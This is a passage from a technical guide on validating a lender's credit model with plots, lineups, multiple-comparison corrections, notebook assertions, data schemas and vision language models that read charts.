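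A density plot replaces each case with a small hump, whose width is called the bandwidth, and adds the humps together. Suppose a fault in the lender's form gives 500 of the 10,000 applicants an income of exactly $60,000, and the other incomes follow a bell curve centred there with a standard deviation of $20,000. With a bandwidth of $1,000, the fault more than doubles the curve's height at $60,000. With a bandwidth of $8,000, it raises the curve there by about 14%, which most people would take for part of the normal peak.

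Two common defaults, Sturges' rule for the number of histogram bins and Silverman's rule for the bandwidth of a density plot, assume that the data follow a single bell curve. They therefore tend to smooth too much when the data are irregular, which is when a check is most needed.

No type of chart was best for every flaw:

| Chart | Found a gap | Found a clump of outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Density plot | 44% | 64% |
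| Dot plot | 47% | 42% |
| Histogram | 26% | 40% |

More smoothing hid gaps and spikes but made outliers easier to find, because it merged scattered points into one visible bump. Analysts should therefore plot the same data with at least two smoothing settings. Individual success rates ranged from 11% to 85%. Because participants had to choose a chart every time, the study can't show how often they overlooked the flaw and how often random variation in another chart misled them.

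Overplotting, where marks cover one another, hides faults in dot plots and scatterplots. By default, each dot in one common plotting tool blocks 70% of what is behind it, so three overlapping dots are already 97% dark and look almost the same as thirty. If each dot blocks about 9% instead, readers can tell ten overlapping dots (60% dark) from fifty (99% dark).

*Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, published in 2025, suggests testing the chart. For each case, the software calculates how much of the area under the curve lies to the left of that case. If the curve fits the data, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1. The 500 identical incomes would all have a share of about 0.5, and that cluster would show that the curve had smoothed away a spike in the data. A simpler check is to count repeated values and look more closely if any value makes up more than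 2% of the data. People often round their incomes, so a repeated value isn't always a fault.

The same paper often recommends quantile dot plots over histograms and density plots. A typical one has 100 dots, each standing for 1% of the cases, so the faulty incomes would add about five dots to one stack. These plots also show sharp limits in the data, such as a minimum loan amount, which density curves with default settings blur. However, most readers don't know quantile dot plots, and a fault that affects fewer than 1% of cases may not move any dots.

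### Charts that look sound but mislead

*Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll, 2020) defines a "mirage" as a chart that seems to support a message until someone examines the data or the design more closely. In one example, an analyst plots world energy use from 2000 to 2012. The total falls sharply in the last year because many countries have no record for 2012. The analyst switches to the average per country to allow for the missing records, and energy use then appears to rise sharply because the only countries left in 2012 are members of the OECD, mostly wealthy countries that use more energy than the rest. Both charts plot their numbers correctly, but neither shows that countries are missing.

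The range of an axis can also create a pattern or hide one. In another of their charts, energy use and life expectancy appear to rise together, although energy use rose by 30% and life expectancy by only 4%. The life expectancy axis starts at 55 years, which stretches the smaller change to match the larger one. Starting every axis at zero isn't a solution, because it can make a change hard to see. If the share of applicants that the lender flags rises from 15% to 17.5%, the line climbs 10 pixels on a 400-pixel-high chart that runs from 0% to 100%. On a chart of the same height that runs from 14% to 18%, it climbs 250 pixels. Neither chart shows whether the change matters, so the analyst has to decide beforehand how large a change must be to matter.

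To find mirages automatically, McNutt and colleagues borrow a method from software testing. They alter the data in a way that should not affect the message, redraw the chart and check whether the message survives:

- Shuffling the order of the rows should leave the picture unchanged. If it doesn't, some marks are covering others.
- Resampling the cases behind each bar should usually leave the bars in the same order. If it doesn't, a few unusual cases or a small sample may be responsible for the difference.
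- Cutting every bar down to the number of records in the smallest one should also preserve the order.

In the loan example, recall is 0.61 in group A and 0.57 in group B. If the lender resampled the defaulters 100 times, group A's bar would be taller in about 92 of the redrawn charts, so the order is fairly stable but not certain. Someone still has to choose how many of the 100 are enough. Resampling also can't replace missing data. In the energy example, it would draw from the same wealthy countries every time, so the false rise would probably still appear.

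### Plotting software that draws the wrong chart

Sometimes the plotting software has a bug, even though the data and settings are fine. *An Empirical Study of Bugs in Data Visualization Libraries* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) covers 564 bugs that users reported in five popular plotting libraries between September 2021 and September 2023. About 40% of them produced an incorrect plot. These bugs are harder to notice than a crash because the user still gets a normal-looking chart.

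One bug affected heat maps in ggplot2, an R library. In the example, a user plots 53,940 diamonds by price and weight, with colour showing how many diamonds fall in each hexagon. The bug gave many hexagons a light blue that only five should have had. With so many diamonds, few people could have recognised the error from memory.

The 40% is a share of known bugs, all of which developers later fixed, so it doesn't show how often plots are wrong. In everyday work, such a bug is probably a much smaller risk than a badly chosen setting. An analyst about to make an important decision can compare a few plotted values with the underlying table or redraw the chart in a second library. Lu and colleagues found that developers commonly use two image-based checks, one of which is comparing two figures from different programs.

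They also asked vision language models, which accept images as well as text, to find the faulty plots. The models detected between 29% and 57% of them, depending on the instructions, and more information didn't always help. Newer models may do better, but a team would need to measure that before relying on one.

### Looking until something turns up

Even a perfect chart can mislead someone who looks at enough of them. Suppose the lender compares recall in 20 separate slices of applicants with the overall recall, and the model is in fact equally good in all of them. Each comparison has a 5% chance of appearing significant. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one does is

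1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

An analyst who reports only the worst slice will therefore report a false problem about two times in three. *Towards Sustainable Insights*, by Binnig, De Stefani and colleagues, gives a deliberately silly example from survey data, in which people who go to saunas were more likely to know that Mike Stonebraker, a computer scientist, is not a character in "The Simpsons".

Analysts can count the comparisons they make with formal tests, but this is much harder with charts, because every time people look at a bar or a line, they compare it with what they expected. They also tend to remember the surprising charts and forget the dozens that looked ordinary.

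Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured how often such findings are false. They generated artificial data in which some pairs of attributes were correlated and the others were unrelated, so they knew which patterns were real. One kind of dataset described people's sleep with 10 attributes, and the other described shopping with 12 (Garg and Wang, 2022, lecture slides, *Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics*). Participants explored the data with a charting tool, thought aloud and wrote down what they found. A typical finding was that people over 55 sleep less than younger people.

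The researchers turned each finding into a precise claim about an average, a spread, a shape, a ranking or a correlation. They checked claims about correlations against the correlations they had built into the data, and tested the other claims on 100 million records generated from the same source. Over 60% of the findings were false.

Participants wrote down about 5.5 findings each. From recordings, eye tracking and follow-up interviews, the researchers identified about 22 more comparisons per person that participants had made but not reported. They then tried three ways of testing the findings at the 5% level:

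| How the researchers tested the findings | Share of confirmed findings that were false |
|---|---|
| On the same data, with no correction | 11% |
| On new data | 4.6% |
| On the same data, correcting for all comparisons, including unreported ones | 6% |

Testing on the same data removed most of the false findings, but it still let through about twice as many as expected at the 5% level. A slice that looks bad by chance will also tend to look bad when tested on the same applicants.

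The participants had no expert knowledge of the data and nothing at stake, so the 60% figure may be too high for experienced analysts working on their own models. The comparison between the three methods is more useful, because retesting the same data is a problem for experts too.

### Fresh data, corrections and written hypotheses

The cleanest remedy is to test a suspicious slice on data that weren't used to find it. The lender can look for weak slices in one half of its held-out applicants and test only the suspicious ones on the other half. Splitting the data makes the estimates less precise. With 500 defaulters instead of 1,000, confidence intervals for recall are about 1.4 times as wide, and a slice that was already small may become too small to test usefully. Waiting for next year's applicants avoids this loss of precision but delays the answer.

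A correction uses all the data but sets a stricter standard. With 20 slices, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of 0.0025 or less. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or below, but it can miss many real problems. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it accepts. The software sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.0025, the second smallest with 0.005, the third with 0.0075 and so on. It then accepts the largest p-value that meets its limit, along with all the smaller ones.

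Suppose the five smallest p-values among the 20 slices are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007, 0.030 and 0.041. Without a correction, all five slices look significant. Three remain significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and one after a Bonferroni correction. If a significant result only leads to further investigation, the lender can probably tolerate a few false alarms and use Benjamini–Hochberg. It might prefer Bonferroni before publicly stating that its model fails a particular group.

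Corrections for multiple comparisons work only if the analyst counts every comparison. The corrected result in the table relied on eye tracking and interviews to count them. No lender would carry these out, and an analyst's own list of comparisons will usually be too short.

*The Garden of Forking Paths in Visualization* (2018) suggests another remedy, regularisation, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. The hierarchical model for small groups of applicants does this. Showing uncertainty on the chart also helps. In *Odds and insights*, Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) found that people made better decisions with displays of uncertainty, and fewer false discoveries than when nothing corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants were paid more for good decisions, so they had a reason to be careful. Sultanum, Bromley and Correll (2024), in *Data Guards*, describe the improvement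 as only partial.

The easiest remedy is to write down the hypothesis before looking, as with explanation plots. If the lender records in advance that it will test recall among applicants under 25, it makes one comparison and needs no correction. But Sultanum and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who approached a dataset with a specific hypothesis were less likely to notice dramatic problems in the data. To address both risks, someone at the lender can explore one part of the data without a hypothesis, write down what they suspect, and test it on the rest.

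### The lineup protocol

Some patterns are easy to see but hard to express as a hypothesis test. For these, an analyst can hide the real plot among plots of data with no real pattern and ask a viewer to pick it out. This is called a lineup, after the police procedure in which a witness tries to pick the suspect from a row of innocent people.

Suppose an analyst thinks that the lender's losses on defaulted loans differ between branches. The procedure is:

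1. State what would be true if there were no pattern. Here, losses would have nothing to do with the branch.
2. Create 19 datasets in which that is true. The analyst can shuffle the branch names among the loans, which keeps every loss and the number of loans per branch but breaks any link between them.
3. Draw all 20 plots with the same code and axes, and remove labels that could give the real one away.
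4. Put the real plot in a random position.
5. Ask people who have not seen the real plot to choose the one that looks most different, and to explain why.
6. Compare the number who chose the real plot with the number expected by chance.

Shuffling works for testing whether two variables are related. To check a model, the analyst usually simulates data from the model instead. For a residual plot, the software generates random errors of the kind the model assumes. For a classifier, it can simulate each applicant's outcome from their score.

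If there is no pattern, one viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of choosing the real plot, which matches the usual 5% level. With five independent viewers, the chance that at least two choose it is

1 − 0.95⁵ − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ = 0.023.

One correct choice among five viewers is weak evidence, because chance alone produces at least one 23% of the time.

The 2.3% is only approximate when everyone sees the same 20 plots. A real plot that contains an odd cluster by chance may attract all five viewers. In the extreme case where they always agree, the chance of a false alarm is 5%, the same as for one viewer. One of the 19 simulated plots can also look so strange that everyone chooses it and misses a real pattern. Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read*, suggest using many viewers and giving them lineups with different simulated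 plots.

A lineup protects against reading too much into a single chart by showing viewers how much pattern chance alone can produce. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2024) mentions a published study in which researchers saw a clear separation between groups in a plot of gene data, although the genes' activity did not differ between the groups. A lineup would have shown whether equally clear separations appear in shuffled data.

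Majumder, Hofmann and Cook compared lineups with conventional tests in 2013, using online workers as viewers. They measured power, the chance of detecting a real pattern. In simple regressions with one or two inputs, lineups had about as much power as the standard t-test for whether an input matters. When they contaminated the data so that the t-test's assumptions no longer held, lineups did much better. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues add that power rose with the number of viewers.

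A lineup is more reliable with more viewers. If each viewer has a 40% chance of spotting a real pattern, at least two of five independent viewers will spot it 66% of the time, and the risk of a false alarm is lower than with one viewer. Majumder and colleagues still considered a lineup unnecessary when a suitable conventional test exists, since finding viewers takes time and money.

A quick lineup for private use takes much less effort. The R package nullabor generates the plots, and an analyst can look at the lineup before seeing the real plot on its own. Li and colleagues recommend making this the normal first look at residuals. An analyst who has already seen the real plot can't judge the lineup fairly and should ask a colleague to look instead.

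### When tests reject and people see nothing

Li and colleagues also used lineups to study the opposite disagreement, in which a test finds a fault that people can't see. They simulated data with a known defect, fitted a straight-line model that didn't account for it and plotted the residuals. Some plots had a curve, shaped like a U, an S, an M or three Us in a row. Others had an uneven spread, shaped like a triangle or a butterfly. Each plot had 50, 100 or 300 points, and the defects ranged from obvious to almost invisible.

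The experiment included 443 participants from an online research platform, who made 7,974 judgements of 1,152 lineups. Each person saw 20 lineups and could choose one plot, several or none. To work out how often viewers agree by chance, the researchers also showed lineups in which no plot had a defect. The main comparison used the lineups whose predictions were spread evenly along the horizontal axis, each judged by 11 people. A lineup counted as rejected by viewers if enough of them chose the real plot to give a p-value of 0.05 or less. The researchers also ran the matching conventional test on the same data, using RESET for curves and the Breusch–Pagan test for uneven spread.

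| Defect | Test rejected | People rejected | Test rejected but people did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 69% | 32% | 37% |
| Uneven spread | 76% | 56% | About 21% |

The reverse happened in only one lineup, where people saw an uneven spread that the test did not detect. That plot had a strong butterfly shape but only 50 points, and the test's p-value was 0.056.

Li and colleagues conclude that conventional tests are too sensitive for checking models, because they often reject over defects too small to affect any later analysis. When the researchers lowered the tests' significance level to 0.001 and below, the tests rejected less often but still disagreed with people about which plots to reject. This shows that people were not simply applying a stricter version of the same test.

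The power of the tests varied greatly with how the predictions were spread along the horizontal axis, while people's varied much less. Unlike people, RESET also depends on a setting for how complex a curve to look for. At the usual value of four, it lost much of its power to detect the triple-U shape, and the researchers recommend six instead. A test can also reject for the wrong reason. In one example, the Breusch–Pagan test rejected a plot whose defect was a curve, which could send an analyst looking for uneven spread.

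The argument that the tests are too sensitive has an important gap, because the experiment measured whether people could see a defect, not whether the defect would harm anyone's decisions. The researchers had created every defect in the table, so the tests were right each time they rejected. Li and colleagues acknowledge that further work is needed to establish how large a defect is too large.

People can also miss defects that matter. In an experiment by Correll and colleagues, participants found planted flaws only 49% of the time, even though the flaws affected 20% to 40% of the points and participants knew what kind to look for. Losing that share of records could ruin a model. Correll and colleagues tested individual judgements, often of charts with poor settings, whereas Li and colleagues combined several people's judgements of standard scatterplots. Both studies used simulated data and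 mostly non-expert viewers. Together they suggest that how easily people can see a defect is a poor guide to how much it matters.

Suppose the lender's model predicts losses on 1,000 defaulted loans, with errors that have a standard deviation of $2,000. On average, it underestimates losses by $300 for loans in the highest and lowest quarters of predicted loss, and overestimates them by $300 for the middle half. Few people would notice such a shallow curve in a plot where the errors are scattered over several thousand dollars. But a test comparing the average error in the outer half of the loans with that in the middle half gives z = 4.7, very strong evidence of a difference.

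Whether this matters depends on what the lender does with the predictions. If it only needs the total, the errors cancel and the model is fine. If it buys insurance for the 250 largest predicted losses, it will buy $75,000 too little cover. The plot and the p-value are the same in both cases. As with drift tests, enough data would make even a trivial error statistically significant.

A better response to a rejection is to estimate the size of the defect, with a confidence interval, and compare it with the amount the lender has already decided it can tolerate. The plot is still useful because it shows where the errors occur and which loans they affect.

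### Letting software read the plot

Li and colleagues expected computer vision to eventually replace human viewers, and the autovi software, described above with residual plots, does part of this. It works like a lineup but needs no volunteers and gives the same answer every time. The visual check becomes a formal test because the rule is fixed before anyone sees the plot.

The software's sensitivity is between people's and that of conventional tests. This may be a convenient compromise for routine checks, but it isn't necessarily right for a particular lender, because the software's neural network has no information about what the errors will cost. The network is more specialised than the general vision language models tested on finding faulty charts, so those models' low detection rates are not evidence against the software.

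### Choosing a plot, a test or both

A statistical test is usually better when the analyst can name the problem in advance and say how large it must be to matter. Otherwise, the analyst needs to look at a plot first.

| Question | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is there anything strange in the applicants' incomes? | Plot, with several settings | Nobody can list every possible fault |
| Is any recorded age below 18? | Test | One bad record matters and may be invisible |
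| Is recall lower for applicants under 25? | Test, with an interval | The question is precise, and bar heights don't show chance |
| Which of 20 slices does the model serve badly? | Both | A plot suggests slices, and a test on new data confirms them |
| Is this odd cluster of points real? | Lineup | No standard test looks for that shape |
| Are the predicted losses accurate enough? | Both | A test measures the error, and a plot shows where it occurs |

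When a test rejects a model but the plot looks fine, the analyst should first redraw the plot with a narrower axis, smaller bins or fainter points. If the defect is still invisible, the analyst should decide what to do based on its estimated size and likely consequences. Ignoring the test is risky when the defect affects a small group of people, because they may contribute only a few points to the plot.

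When a plot suggests a problem but the test finds nothing, the analyst should check what the test can detect. RESET tests for curvature and would probably miss an unusual cluster, and a test on 50 cases may miss almost anything. If the test is suitable and has enough data, the pattern may well be due to chance, and a lineup or a new sample can help settle the question. Drawing more charts of the same data won't help settle it, because each chart is another opportunity to find a spurious pattern.

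## Turning an observation into a repeatable test

A judgement made from a chart needs checking again when the model, the data or the code changes, but nothing in a notebook prompts anyone to do so. If the lender retrains its model in July, the notebook still contains the plot of scores from March, which looks fine but describes a model the lender no longer uses.

Rerunning an old notebook to refresh its charts often fails. *Automated Assertion Generation and Regression Testing for Machine Learning Notebooks* (Yao, Nimje and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 1.4 million notebooks in which fewer than 25% ran without errors and only 4% reproduced the expected results. An assertion at least makes the original judgement explicit, so a computer can repeat it whenever the model or data change.

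### From a chart to an assertion

Suppose the analyst plots the scores of the 1,000 held-out defaulters and sees that most of them are above the threshold of 0.2. Turning this into a test takes five steps:

1. Name the property. "The scores look good" is too vague to test, but "the model flags most defaulters at a threshold of 0.2" is specific enough.
2. Choose a statistic. Recall measures this property directly.
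3. Set a reference and a tolerance. Recall was 0.60, and the lender decides to accept a drop of up to 0.03.
4. Decide what a failure triggers. A retrained model that fails doesn't go into service. If a model already in use fails, the lender investigates, because the right response depends on the cause.
5. Keep the plot for diagnosis.

The test itself is one line:

`assert recall >= 0.57, "Recall too low: compare the score plot with March"`

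Python displays the quoted text if the condition is false. These messages help colleagues who did not write the test, but people often leave them out. In the public notebooks that Shome and colleagues collected for their 2024 study, assertions of any kind were uncommon, and only 31.7% of those written with Python's built-in `assert` statement had a failure message.

The analyst still needs the plot because a recall of 0.54 does not show what went wrong. If the new plot shows every defaulter's score a little lower than in March, the model may be badly calibrated. If it shows 60 defaulters in a clump near zero and the rest unchanged, the analyst should look up those 60 records first.

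The reference should normally stay fixed. If the lender instead compares each new model with the one before, recall can fall from 0.60 to 0.58, then 0.56, then 0.54 without any single drop exceeding a tolerance of 0.03.

### Choosing the tolerance

Suppose the model's true recall is 0.60 and the lender measures it on a new sample of 1,000 defaulters. The standard error is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000) = 0.0155, so a floor of 0.57 is 1.94 standard errors below the true value. Chance alone will push the measured recall below the floor about 2.6% of the time. If true recall drops to 0.55, the test fails about 90% of the time, as it should. Moving the floor changes both figures:

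| Floor | False alarms when true recall is 0.60 | Detection when true recall is 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.56 | 0.5% | 74% |
| 0.57 | 2.6% | 90% |
| 0.58 | 10% | 97% |
| 0.59 | 26% | 99% |

The best floor depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. A fall from 0.60 to 0.55 means the lender misses 50 more defaulters in every 10,000 applicants, while a false alarm takes some of an analyst's time. A lender that makes large loans and can investigate alarms quickly might prefer a floor of 0.58. Analysts make the same trade-off when they set the limits on a control chart.

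The trade-off is worse with less data. On 250 defaulters, a floor of 0.57 gives a false alarm 17% of the time. Lowering the floor to 0.54 brings the false-alarm rate back to 2.6%, but the test then detects a fall to 0.55 only 38% of the time. At 400 applicants a week, the lender needs 25 weeks of applications to collect 1,000 defaulters, and then has to wait to see who defaults.

The reference recall of 0.60 is also uncertain, because the lender estimated it from a sample. If true recall was 0.585 when the lender approved the model and hasn't changed since, a floor of 0.57 gives a false alarm about 17% of the time.

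These figures don't apply when the lender retrains the model and tests it on the same 1,000 defaulters. An unusually easy or hard sample then affects both models alike, and much of the remaining variation comes from randomness in training. To measure the effect of this randomness, the lender can train the model several times with different random seeds and see how much recall varies.

### What assertions leave out

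A test of recall covers only part of what the analyst saw. Suppose a retrained model still flags 600 of the 1,000 defaulters but now flags 3,000 of the 9,000 good applicants instead of 900. The recall test would still pass, but a plot of both groups' scores would show the problem. The lender could add a second test that fails if the false positive rate exceeds 0.106. If the model's underlying rate had not changed, this test would fail by chance about 3% of the time on 9,000 new good applicants. With both tests, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 5%.

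In their 2024 proposal to translate charts into assertions, Shome and colleagues report that assertions in public notebooks often fail to capture everything the related chart shows, but they don't say how often. They searched GitHub and found 54,070 Python notebooks containing the word "assert". Of these, 1,764 used popular data-science libraries and had an assertion below a chart. They read the code in all 1,764 and found 269 pairs in which the assertion was related to the chart. Because they only searched for notebooks containing "assert", the 269 pairs can't show how common the practice is among notebooks in general.

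The proposal also describes an early trial with ChatGPT 4.0 on six of the pairs. The researchers gave it the image, the code that drew the chart, or both, and collected 18 responses. All 18 contained assertions about properties visible in the chart, even those based only on the code. Eight closely matched the original assertion, and the other ten were valid alternatives. The trial is mainly of historical interest because it was tiny and did not test whether the assertions would catch a fault.

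Sometimes a notebook already displays a true-or-false check, such as whether all the expected columns are present after a conversion step. In their September 2026 study, Shome and colleagues propose turning such checks into assertions, so that a failure stops the program. This improvement takes little effort because the analyst has already chosen what to check and the rule for checking it.

### Generating assertions automatically

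Yao and colleagues go further and generate the assertions automatically. Their tool, NBTestGen, finds steps in a notebook that load data, define a model or measure its performance. It then runs the notebook 30 times with different random seeds, records the results and writes assertions that allow for the variation between runs. The figures below come from the version of the paper for a software-engineering conference in October 2026.

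The tolerance comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite mean and variance. At most 1/k² of the values can be k or more standard deviations from the mean, so k has to be 10 to guarantee covering at least 99% of them.

Suppose the lender retrains its model 30 times, and recall on the same defaulters averages 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.004. At 99% confidence, the tolerance is 0.04, so the assertion accepts any recall from 0.56 to 0.64. If the results were normally distributed, a range from 0.59 to 0.61 would be enough. The wider range avoids false alarms, but a genuine fall to 0.57 would pass.

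This assertion also fails if recall is too high, which can be useful. When Yao and colleagues planted extreme values in one notebook's data, the model's accuracy rose to 0.982, which would have passed a test that set only a minimum.

A companion framework, NBTest, attaches each assertion to a notebook cell and runs it after that cell finishes. A failed assertion does not stop the notebook, as an ordinary Python assertion would, so the analyst can keep working. A team can also run all the assertions together whenever someone changes the code. The developers of SHAP, a tool for explaining model predictions, accepted a change from the researchers that added NBTest to SHAP's automatic checks.

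NBTestGen produced 21,542 assertions for 585 notebooks from five Kaggle competitions, an average of about 37 each. It found nothing to check in 50 of the notebooks. About 85% of the assertions concerned the data, such as column names and averages, 11% concerned performance and 4% the structure of the model. Generating them took an average of 1.57 hours per notebook, mostly because each notebook was run 30 times.

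The researchers also tried nbval, an older tool that compares a notebook's new output with its saved output. About 12% of its checks failed every time, even though the code had not changed. Plot comparisons almost always failed because the information stored with the image differed. Testing the numbers behind a plot is therefore better than testing whether the image is identical.

### How many faults the generated assertions catch

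To measure detection, Yao and colleagues planted 4,917 faults, such as duplicated rows, wrong labels and missing layers in a neural network. The assertions caught 72.21% of them at the recommended confidence level of 0.99. The results at other levels were:

| Confidence level | Tolerance (standard deviations) | Passes on unchanged notebooks | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 96.93% | 82% |
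| 0.7 | 1.8 | 98.58% | 78% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 100.00% | 72% |
| 0.999 | 32 | 100.00% | 71% |

The pass rate of 100.00% is rounded, since 16 of the 21,542 assertions sometimes failed on unchanged notebooks. Widening the tolerance more than twentyfold reduced detection by only 11 points, probably because most assertions check properties of the data that barely vary between runs. The choice of tolerance matters more for a measure that does vary, such as recall.

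Assertions about performance caught about 10% of the faults planted in the data, compared with 84% for assertions about the data. Some of these faults did little immediate harm, because models can often perform well despite small errors in their data. But a lender that tests only recall will still miss much corrupted data.

The true detection rate may be higher than 72%, because 43 of the 70 undetected faults the researchers examined made no observable difference to the program. Of those 43, 28 changed only the random seed.

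In a second experiment, Yao and colleagues generated assertions from the latest version of each of 90 notebooks and applied them to 531 older versions. At least one assertion failed in 370 of the older versions (69.68%). The researchers describe these as real-world regressions, meaning changes that made something worse, but this is an assumption. They reasoned that the latest version is likely to be the most stable, so older ones may contain faults, but they did not confirm a fault in each version.

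People also change competition notebooks to try new ideas. Some assertions failed because the older version dropped different columns or used a different number of decision trees, and neither is necessarily a mistake. An assertion about performance failed in only 119 of the 531 versions. The experiment is good evidence that the assertions detect changes, but much weaker evidence that they identify harmful ones.

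The tool also treats the notebook's current behaviour as correct, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the lender runs NBTestGen while its clean-up script still enters 38 for some defaulters' missing ages. That fault makes the AUROC too high, and the tool records the inflated value as the expected one. The assertion passes while the fault remains and may fail when someone fixes it. Someone who knows the subject should therefore review generated assertions, preferably alongside the plots, before a team relies on them.

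In a user study, 17 developers, 15 of them graduate students, rated the generated assertions an average of 4.24 out of 5 for usefulness. One task was to find a planted bug using the assertions, but the study did not measure whether the developers would have found fewer bugs without them.

### Data schemas

Many checks on data don't need repeated runs, because the analyst already knows what the data should look like. A data schema is a written list of these expectations, usually one or more for each column. TensorFlow Data Validation applies a schema to each new batch of data, and Great Expectations does the same job with separate rules. The lender's schema might include:

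| Column | Rule | Fault it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Above zero for at least 99% of applicants | A form that records incomes as zero |
| Date of birth | Missing for at most 0.5% of applicants | Dates lost when files go to a collection agency |
| Application channel | Online, phone or branch | A misspelt or unknown channel |

The lender's new form recorded an income of zero for 63 of 400 applicants, so almost 16% of the records broke the first rule. A check before scoring would have caught the fault before the model refused anyone. The second rule works only if it runs before the clean-up script, which replaces missing values with plausible ones.

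A schema also needs maintenance. If the lender launches a phone app, the third rule rejects every application from it until someone adds the new channel. Some faults pass every rule, such as when applicants enter their monthly income instead of their annual income. To catch that, the lender could add an allowed range for the median or the 10th percentile of income.

Shome and colleagues (2026) point out that both tools require people to write the schema separately, although analysts often display the same information in their notebooks. They suggest that software could record those values during a successful run and propose rules from them. Someone would still have to choose which values to keep, because the number of columns should usually stay the same next month but the number of applicants will probably change.

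### Language models that read charts

A team could also give a chart to a language model that accepts images and ask whether anything looks wrong. This would be easy to repeat for hundreds of charts, and recent models read ordinary charts well. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (Seto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on a modified version of a 53-question test of chart reading. GPT-5.2 Pro answered 91% correctly and Gemini 3 Flash 94%. Each did better on 47 of the questions than members of the public did on the original test. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80%, partly because the marking program rejected some correct answers that came with long explanations.

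Despite their high averages, the three models had some serious weaknesses. When asked to read a value from a scatterplot, they were right between 0% and 33% of the time, compared with 85% for people.

Leading models score 80% to 90% on older chart benchmarks but do worse on professional charts. *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 tasks collected from specialists, such as reading a child's expected height from a growth chart. The best model in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 45.0% of attempts. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed, so this figure probably underestimates how well models read professional charts in general. The models also had no tools for zooming in.

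Models often found the correct curve but misread its value. Settings that allow more reasoning improved scores in 11 of 12 comparisons, by a median of 4.5 points. But in many failed attempts, the model reasoned at length from a misread value instead of rechecking the chart.

*PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of such errors with 1,119 questions about figures from biology papers. The best of 16 models came within 5% of the true value for 87.5% of questions, but within 2% for only 73.8%. Models tended to report the nearest labelled mark on the axis. In one chart, a bar reached 4.99 but the last label was 4, and eight of the models answered exactly 4. The models also had trouble with logarithmic axes, where a small error in position can be a large error in value.

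An error of 5% is too large for the lender's test. If true recall is 0.60, a reading within 5% could be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.63. That uses up the whole tolerance and leaves no room for sampling error. If recall has fallen to 0.55, a reading within 5% could still be 0.57, and the model would then pass.

### Misleading charts

Chart design can mislead language models as well as people. In *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026) made 800 pairs of charts. The charts in each pair showed the same data, but one had a misleading design, such as a shortened axis or confusing colours. Ten models answered the same question about each chart on a seven-point scale.

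Upside-down axes increased the models' errors the most. For eight of the ten models, they added 2.0 to 2.6 points to the average error, on a scale where two points separate a moderate rise from no clear trend. For the two Gemini models, they added only 0.2 and 0.4 points. The study used older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so current ones may do better.

Most models did better when they first extracted the chart's data and structure, including the direction of each axis. With this step, the average error that misleading designs added for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 76%. The method depends on accurate extraction, and *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (2026) reports that current models reliably reconstruct a table's layout but struggle to recover precise values.

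Asking a model to look for misleading features is less promising. Seto and colleagues showed their three models 285 charts from which they had removed the misleading elements. Claude Opus 4.5 still reported 250 problems, GPT-5.2 Pro 418 and Gemini 3 Flash 625. Some of these were matters of opinion, such as whether a chart was too small, but a team that received one or two such warnings per chart would soon ignore them.

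### Reading the picture or using the data

If the underlying data are available, it is almost always better to calculate from them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with an AI agent, Claude Code, which answered 500 questions using either the figures from a paper or the data behind them:

| What the agent received | Answers within 5% | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 90.0% | $0.41 | 139 seconds |
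| Data tables | 97.4% | $0.11 | 51 seconds |
| Both | 98.2% | $0.12 | 51 seconds |

When the agent had only the figures, it repeatedly enlarged them and often measured pixel positions, but when it had both, it opened a figure for only 20 of the 500 questions. Simpler tests are consistent with this. In one comparison in *Format Matters* (2025), 11 of 12 models did better with a table than with a chart of the same information.

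The lender can test a known quantity such as recall with ordinary code, which calculates it exactly and gives the same answer every time. A language model isn't needed to run the test, but it can help by writing the assertion, which a person can review once and reuse.

Working from the chart image makes sense when the underlying data are unavailable, as with a chart in a supplier's report. The result is an estimate, so the lender should ask for the original figures before making an important decision.

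Comparing a model's readings of a chart with the underlying data also makes sense when the chart might be wrong, perhaps because of a plotting-library bug. While checking their questions, Zhang and colleagues found eight published figures that appeared to disagree with the data the figures' authors had supplied. In one, a bar that should have reached 8.28 stopped at about 7.7. GPT-5.6 Sol's readings matched the figure instead of the data in all eight cases, so this comparison would have exposed the discrepancies. A lender could run it on charts it plans to publish. Because a mismatch could also mean that the model misread the chart, a person should check each one before anyone changes the chart.
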